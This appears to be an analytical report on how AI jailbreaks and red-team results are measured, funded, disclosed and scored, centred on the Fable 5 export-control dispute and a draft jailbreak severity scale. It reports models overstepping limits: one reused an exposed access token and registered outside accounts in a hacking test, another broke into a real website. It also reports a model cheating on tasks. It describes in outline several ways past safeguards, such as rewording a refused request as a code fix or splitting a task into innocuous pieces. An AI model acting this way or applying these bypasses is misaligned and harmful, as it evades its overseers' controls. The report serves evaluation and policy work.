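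Crosley describes how Anthropic soon reduced what auto mode approves without asking, in releases on September 1 and 2. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that the changes stop this attack. On October 22, it announced in a note added to the August article that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The article still gives the July result and doesn't mention Rehberger's attack or a new test. The July and August results are both for earlier versions of Claude Code, so neither gives a success rate for the current version.

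## Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

Anthropic commissioned the test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attacks succeeded, while Rehberger, who found a successful attack, was not working for the company. Differences in method can explain both results, but a reader who knew only who had paid whom might suspect one of them. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. Demonstrating bias requires showing that the incentive changed the result, ideally by having testers with and without the incentive attack the same system under the same conditions. Such evidence is scarce, so most of the biases below are possible rather than demonstrated.

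### How money could change a rate

A developer that orders a test chooses the firm, decides what it may attack and picks which results to quote. Choosing which results to quote can shift the reported success rate even if everyone is honest. Suppose three firms each try 100 independent attacks on a model, and each attack has a 5% chance of success. On average, the lowest of the three measured rates will be about 3.2% and the highest about 6.9%. A developer could quote the lowest rate and a critic the highest, both from genuine tests.

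Developers leave results out, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their bounties. It is unclear whether these omissions make models look safer or less safe, since an unreported bounty may have gone well or badly.

A developer can also take part in the grading. According to *Gray Swan*, an online summary of the firm's work on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading errors in a prompt injection benchmark and published rates based on the new grading. Fixing errors is good practice, but a developer has more reason to look for failed attacks graded as successes than for successful attacks graded as failures. Rechecking a random sample of attacks from each grade would guard against that.

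Security vendors have the opposite incentive, because a high attack success rate helps sell the products meant to lower it. The evidence that this distorts their results is mixed. SPLX reported that its own hardened prompt scored slightly worse than a basic one. Conley and Chang favoured prompts that tend to succeed in their study for Cisco, which raises its rates, but testers with nothing to sell make the same choice. Cisco is now adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to AI Defense, a security product it sells, according to Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026). Anthropic's models did fairly well in Cisco's study six months earlier. Nothing suggests that the deal influenced that study, but Cisco's next ranking will include one of its own suppliers.

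Bug bounties provide the clearest evidence of payment's effect. Anthropic's first bounty paid for answers that satisfied an automated grader, and the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Bounty hunters also earn nothing for a careful record of 500 failures, so their reports show how attacks succeed but not how often. Unpaid researchers also have an incentive to report only successes, since few people share a screenshot of a refusal. Some report failures anyway, as veganmosfet did by including the four runs that auto mode blocked along with the six that worked.

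Companies that assess a model may have financial ties to its developer, to a competitor or to both. Amazon, which reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, has invested in Anthropic, sells access to its models and develops competing ones. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would assess it from the inside. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, but acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.

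Nonprofits can avoid fees. METR, which evaluates frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Government institutes don't depend on fees either. But both need developers to grant them more access than an ordinary account provides, and a harsh report could make the next invitation less likely.

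### Gray Swan as seller, organiser and judge

Gray Swan combines more of these roles than most testers because it publicly ranks the same developers who buy its tests and help fund its prizes. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers comparisons with rival models, attack data for safety training, and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Developers of open-weight models can pay for training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. Companies that use AI can buy Shade, which attacks their agents, and Cygnal, a filter trained on attacks that work against the latest frontier models.

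These businesses create opposing incentives. High attack success rates help sell Cygnal, but the developers who pay for tests prefer low ones. An obviously lenient ranking would also be bad for business, because developers pay for results that outsiders will believe.

Gray Swan's rankings could also favour paying developers without any deliberate favouritism. Its contestants discover attacks, a paying developer trains its next model to resist them, and Gray Swan then ranks that model using attacks from the same contestants. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, so customers shouldn't be able to train on the exact test, but training on closely related attacks would probably still help. A developer that bought no data could rank lower with an equally secure model because that model hadn't been trained against these contestants' methods.

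The public results can't show whether this happens, because a firm could report them honestly and still give its customers an advantage through the data it sells them. But they are evidence against Gray Swan being generally lenient towards its customers. Its rate for GPT-6 Astra was about forty times OpenAI's own figure, and OpenAI published both. The tracker also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated on 18.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, although Gray Swan works for both companies.

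Gray Swan now also appears to be ranking its own work. On December 2, it added a prompt injection result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The version's label, "Gray Swan Cygnet", shows the company's connection to it. Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for models that it hardens against attack.

The company discloses a fair amount:

- It named the sponsors of its 2025 contest. Gray Swan's *Latest News* attributes the prize pool for a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 to Gray Swan and "leading AI labs", without naming the labs in its summary.
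- It reports paying over $1 million in prizes in total, and states that its own researchers write the benchmarks and publish every result.
- The tracker has an independence policy, a log of changes and a way to report errors.
- In a 2024 statement, Gray Swan disclosed that one of its advisers, Dan Hendrycks, was associated with SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. It promised not to design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements.

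The promise applied only to that bill, which the governor vetoed. Gray Swan now advertises documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors" on its sales page, so new testing laws would probably bring the company business. The tracker's front page doesn't show which ranked developers are customers or which have received attack data. With this information, readers could check whether customers do better on Gray Swan's tests than on tests run by others.

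### How access affects what testers find

An outside tester's access may range from an ordinary account to on-site work at the developer's office. The terms of access can affect the result as much as the tester's skill does.

| Terms of access | Likely effect on the number of breaks found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Fewer, because the tester meets every safeguard and may lose the account |
| Early access | More, because the developer has not yet fixed what testers report |
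| Lowered safeguards | More, often by a wide margin |
| Short deadline | Fewer, especially for attacks that take days to develop |
| Knowledge of the defences | More, because the tester can study each layer separately |

Deadlines matter most when breaks are rare. If a team finds one break per 40 hours on average, at a constant rate, it has a 39% chance of finding at least one in 20 hours (half a working week) and an 86% chance in 80 hours (two weeks). A developer could therefore change the likely result from "none found" to at least one break by allowing the longer period. This is why AISI's unfinished work on Fable 5 is hard to interpret.

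Knowledge of the defences can matter even more. Suppose a system has two layers of defence, and each independently fails against 1 attempt in 100. A tester who sees only whether the whole attack worked must beat both at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average. A tester who can try each layer separately needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 200 in all, provided the two methods still work when combined. The second figure greatly overstates how easily a stranger could break the system in an afternoon, but it may be closer to what a patient attacker could do after working out how the system is built.

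Developers can also tighten these terms after something goes wrong. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limits of one of AISI's hacking tests. It reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In a separate test by Irregular, a configuration error connected the test environment to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name matched a fictional target's. OpenAI then promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. The review is clearly justified, but tighter rules would also give any developer a respectable reason to refuse a test it didn't want, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that kind of refusal from one based on real safety concerns.

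### What testers may publish

A tester under contract often can't publish without the developer's agreement. Bounty participants sign confidentiality terms, and a firm hired for a private test normally delivers its report to the client. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because a working jailbreak can do harm if it is published before the developer fixes the weakness. But when only favourable results appear in public, readers can't tell whether there were unfavourable ones.

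METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best documented example of a compromise. METR measured how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how often attacks succeed, but a red team could work on the same terms. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

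In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that these details could help its competitors move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

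These terms did allow METR to disagree in public. In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Because of heavy redaction, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this disagreement. Such redaction would be worse for an attack success rate, which would be almost impossible to interpret without its goals, attempt budget and grading rules.

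Two months earlier, Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. The November review is some evidence that METR will publish a conclusion Anthropic doesn't share, but it doesn't address the objection about authority. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous.

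### Testing without permission

People without a contract can publish what they like, but they may not be allowed to run the test. Developers' usage policies commonly forbid bypassing safeguards without authorisation. Someone who does so from an ordinary account risks losing it and may worry about being sued. These risks can affect the published attack success rates, because a ban ends a test early and cautious researchers choose other targets.

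In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. That October, American copyright authorities declined to exempt AI red-teaming from the law against breaking digital locks. They reasoned that the main obstacle to such testing was companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't have changed.

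Europe has gone further than the United States. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators, but not all users, free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing and publishing, as long as they meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the developer's disclosure procedure. A developer may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

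American testers still depend largely on each company's own policy. A bounty invitation lets them test within the bounty's scope, but they may need another agreement to study a different harm or publish freely.

### Who sets the rules for evaluators

The EU code also covers tests before release. Signing it is voluntary, although the AI Act's underlying duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are mandatory. A developer that signs must bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose such risks, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it searches and finds no suitable evaluator. The second exception could become important because the developer itself does the searching.

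California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws rely mainly on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from June 2026, would go further by requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their tests and risk reports and publish the review. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence this autumn made a pledge, which is weaker than a legal duty, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

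Any such requirement needs a definition of independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic under which it sells services based on Claude, though that business is probably too small a part of its revenue to amount to dependence.

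The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a longer standard called AEF-1. It includes a question on whether any evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have recently left a developer or finished consulting for one, or who are discussing a job there. One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for allowing an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for having no way to deal with evaluators' hope of future access.

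These cases show gaps in the standard, not mistakes in the evaluations. The gap on recent employment disclosure should be easy to close, because AEF-1 could copy rules that journals already have. Dependence on future access is much harder to fix by disclosure, since nearly every evaluator with special access would have to disclose it.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

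Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports critics' objection that evaluators would need no licence. This is a serious weakness, because the payment rule prevents a bonus for a favourable result but doesn't stop a developer from rehiring a lenient firm and dropping a strict one. A licensing body could require proof of competence and exclude firms that repeatedly missed obvious problems. However, licensing could shut out small teams, and regulators would first need an agreed way to test evaluators' competence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a similar proposal from OpenAI and found the rules for assessors and their measurements far less developed than the provisions overriding state law. Even licensed evaluators would have an incentive to please the developer unless someone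 else chose them.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill before Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate because a circulated draft shows lawmakers what a company would accept.

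On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more ambitious outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists five principles for legislation, including one on testing and auditing and another on embedded evaluators. In September, he had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Legislation could require developers to grant access, which would prevent them from withdrawing it after a critical report.

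Amodei's outline is not yet a bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled but could move forward when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, even if the White House remains unreceptive.

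## Judging how serious a reported jailbreak is

An attack success rate counts every success equally, even though one may produce a routine code review and another a working cyberattack. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks because of a dispute over one jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do work it had first refused, and Anthropic, the American government and outside security experts disagreed about whether this put anyone in danger.

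### Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model with prompting help from several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

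Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place.

The point about other models is plausible, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but only Anthropic has the logs to prove it. The point about classifiers is weaker. Anthropic's launch post lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Psychological manipulation isn't on the list, and explosives may not be covered either. For those subjects, the model's own refusals were probably the main safeguard, so getting past them was a real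 jailbreak, though a minor one if the answers were already public. The system prompt matters even less, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

The two sides were also using different definitions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Three weeks later, Anthropic defined jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The later definition is more useful because it lets people report a safeguard failure as a jailbreak without also having to prove that the failure was dangerous.

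Outsiders mostly used the broader meaning. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reports that people bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI security company 0DIN found that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. It had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These counts suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than earlier models but still vulnerable. They don't show how harmful the answers were, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks.

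### Amazon's report and the export controls

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

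The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government has published little of its reasoning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. It also notes that the main rule he cited applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

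Unnamed officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no export controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. Whichever account of the phone calls is right, the calls are evidence of how the company behaved and don't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

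### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison (2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

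Anthropic's account sounds slightly more serious. The company says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions may refer to the same material, because a script that tests a fix often has to trigger the original flaw.

Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks a model that couldn't help with this would be much less useful to them. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and that about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories argued that Anthropic's most capable models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than the letter because she had read the report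 and, as she acknowledges, her fellow signatories hadn't. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she had campaigned against badly drafted export controls before.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and later posts, Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things, that the bypass was narrow, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

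The hours of testing are relevant to how strong the safeguards were overall, but not to Amazon's finding, which nobody had shown to be universal. Testers had found narrow jailbreaks before the launch. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, a bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. AISI's red-teamers had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published all of this on June 9, so if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing the model, the government arguably had grounds to act that day.

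### Whether it matters that other models can do the same

Anthropic tested its first argument and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5. This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained added little to what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

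Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it. Even if the output was harmless because the information was already public, that doesn't show the safeguard worked. The developer still needs to know whether the same rewording would have obtained harmful information that isn't public.

Amazon's experiment, as Moussouris describes it, couldn't show whether the method exposed abilities that only Fable 5 has, because the flaws were either already known or planted by the researchers, and weaker models could find them too. To find out, a tester would have to try the method on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the method exposed no unique abilities, while the officials quoted by Fox Business claim it exposed all of them. Neither side has published a test of this kind that would support its claim.

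Anthropic's comparison also reports only that weaker models could find the flaws, not how often they did or at what cost. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is useful to an attacker if the alternative needs fifty tries. Weaker models may also have learned about the already public flaws in training, which would make them look closer to Fable 5 than they are on new code.

The government seems to have worried mainly about what the model could do without its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't pass the bar that Mythos had set. If that is the concern, even a harmless answer can be alarming when it shows that the safeguards can be bypassed. This was a good reason to investigate urgently, but not to impose an immediate ban without evidence that the method led to anything more dangerous. No such evidence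 has become public. Anthropic has the better case on the known facts, though many of them come from the company itself.

### The fix and what it cost

The government lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. The remaining controls on Fable 5 ended on June 30, and users regained access on July 1. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

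By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic published no block rate for variations on it.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra false positives. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, but whether the fix is meaningful depends on how well the classifier handles reworded prompts.

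Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict is striking because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, and the safeguards it tested include those in place when the department acted. But Anthropic, whose safeguards were being assessed, gives only a brief summary, without any attack success rates or description of the tests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes too far in reporting that CAISI verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic does not claim.

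### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks a request that is probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of them. On June 30, Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. On June 12, it had described Amazon's finding as more serious, calling it a potential narrow jailbreak.

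Breadth is a rough guide to danger because an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them. But a narrow jailbreak can be very serious if the one task it unblocks is dangerous, such as finding an unknown flaw in software that hospitals rely on. By contrast, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a universal jailbreak that got the first version of ChatGPT to answer almost anything. That jailbreak was less dangerous because the model was far less capable than Fable 5.

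### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Software companies score ordinary security flaws from 0 to 10 with a system called CVSS. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, so developers and governments have no shared way to decide which ones need an urgent response. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

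| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
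| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns how much the attacker has to know about prompting AI models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert's judgment to pick the working answers out of many bad ones.

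Reviewers add up the four scores to get a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software or has no quick fix.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0, since many weaker models could do the same. If the officials were right that the method unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, it would score far higher. The scale couldn't have settled the dispute by itself, but using it would have focused both sides on the most important question, which was what the method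 could do on harder problems.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's severity level depends on when it is scored. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, logging software built into a vast number of other programs, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find the vulnerability at that time, when no other tool could, and rates it as severe. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

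Judging a jailbreak's severity against what other tools can already do makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a severity level needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without them, a fall in the average severity of jailbreaks found in a company's models could mean that its safeguards had improved or only that other models had caught up.

### Objections to the draft

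The most obvious problem is that a developer drafted the scale and would use it to score jailbreaks of its own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring flaws, and would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, which covers AI vulnerabilities more broadly.

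The conflict of interest matters most for capability gain, because whoever scores it chooses the comparison models and decides what counts as the same result. A developer can set the level to zero if it finds one weaker model that reproduces the jailbreak's output. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself in June, when it was facing a ban. Its results may well be correct, but it had a strong incentive to find a model that could match Fable 5.

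Comparing each jailbreak with existing tools also makes the standard less strict over time. As the public gets more capable models, abilities that would have been alarming a year earlier become the baseline, and jailbreaks that unlock them score zero. If two developers released equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each could argue that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing because the other model was already available. Anthropic's approach correctly measures the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it can't show whether the total risk from all models is acceptable.

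Publicity also affects the score. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the maximum once anyone publishes it. Publication does increase the danger, because attackers can then read about the method. But a developer could use the rule to blame an outside tester for making a jailbreak severe, and the rule may also underrate the chance that an attacker finds the same method independently.

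The draft's four axes also ignore where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers, even if the jailbreak is the same. CVSS has a similar weakness, because it measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or whether the affected machine is exposed. For this reason, the American government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines. Anthropic has mentioned active use in an attack as one sign of the most severe kind of jailbreak, but none of the draft's axes measures it.

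CNAS proposes that the government run the process instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and then score it. Two of the criteria, universality and the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, closely resemble Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. A third is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, is whether it works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, and it is a useful addition because AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 worked better for single answers than for long tasks.

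Having someone other than the developer reproduce the jailbreak and run the comparisons would remove the worst conflict of interest. But the government wasn't neutral in June either, and it would have been judging a threat that its own officials had already announced. Whoever does the scoring should name the comparison models and publish the results, as far as is safe.

### Changes since July

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a revised version of the draft. Its September system card for Fable 5.1 lists the same four axes and describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that adds a lot to attackers' abilities. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak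 that took months to find might not be critical.

Anthropic has changed its rules more than its scale. Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, though it still blocks searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need help. The current policy also permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw but aren't working exploits. Much of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass, which supports Moussouris's view that the original behaviour was mostly ordinary defensive work. The new rules also mean that counts of successful attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 aren't directly comparable.

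Nobody seems to have publicly reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic reported in September that contracted testers had found none for Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to two of 100 questions that could serve either attack or defence.

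Trajectory Labs came closest to a serious break of Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours, its red-teamers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks that each required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Anthropic decided that one of the 11 was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy also allowed, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

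Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the capability gain close to zero. It doesn't report having tested this. To score these jailbreaks properly, someone would have to give the same tasks to the weaker model alone and count the exploits it produced.

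## Repeating a test and reporting it so that others can

To check a result such as Trajectory Labs' ten partial breaks of Fable 5.1, an outsider would need the same model, safeguards, attacks and grading rules. Usually at least one of these is secret or no longer exists.

### Why a second test gives a different number

Developers often change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Fable 5 has had at least three sets since June. The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is dated June 2026, when the public could use Fable 5 only from the 9th to the 12th, so the study probably tested the launch classifiers. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had retrained the cyber classifier. In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens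 Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic had announced at launch that it would keep refining the safeguards, and customers benefit from that, but nobody outside the company can now repeat the June study on the same system.

Outsiders sometimes discover a change in a model's behavior only by measuring it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 expert-written biology prompts. Between October 6 and November 5, most models' scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Two testers working a week apart could have published very different but correct false-refusal rates for that model.

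Some changes are harder to detect. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models without telling users when this was happening. thezvi quotes the plan in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and notes that Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours. If the plan had stayed in place, a tester working on that subject could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce.

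The account used for testing can also affect the result. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, and improved its safeguards' use of context from other conversations. A red-teamer who attacks the model all week may well be flagged, so a prompt that worked on Monday could fail on Friday but still work from a colleague's new account. Attempts from one account therefore aren't independent, although most of the usual statistics assume they are.

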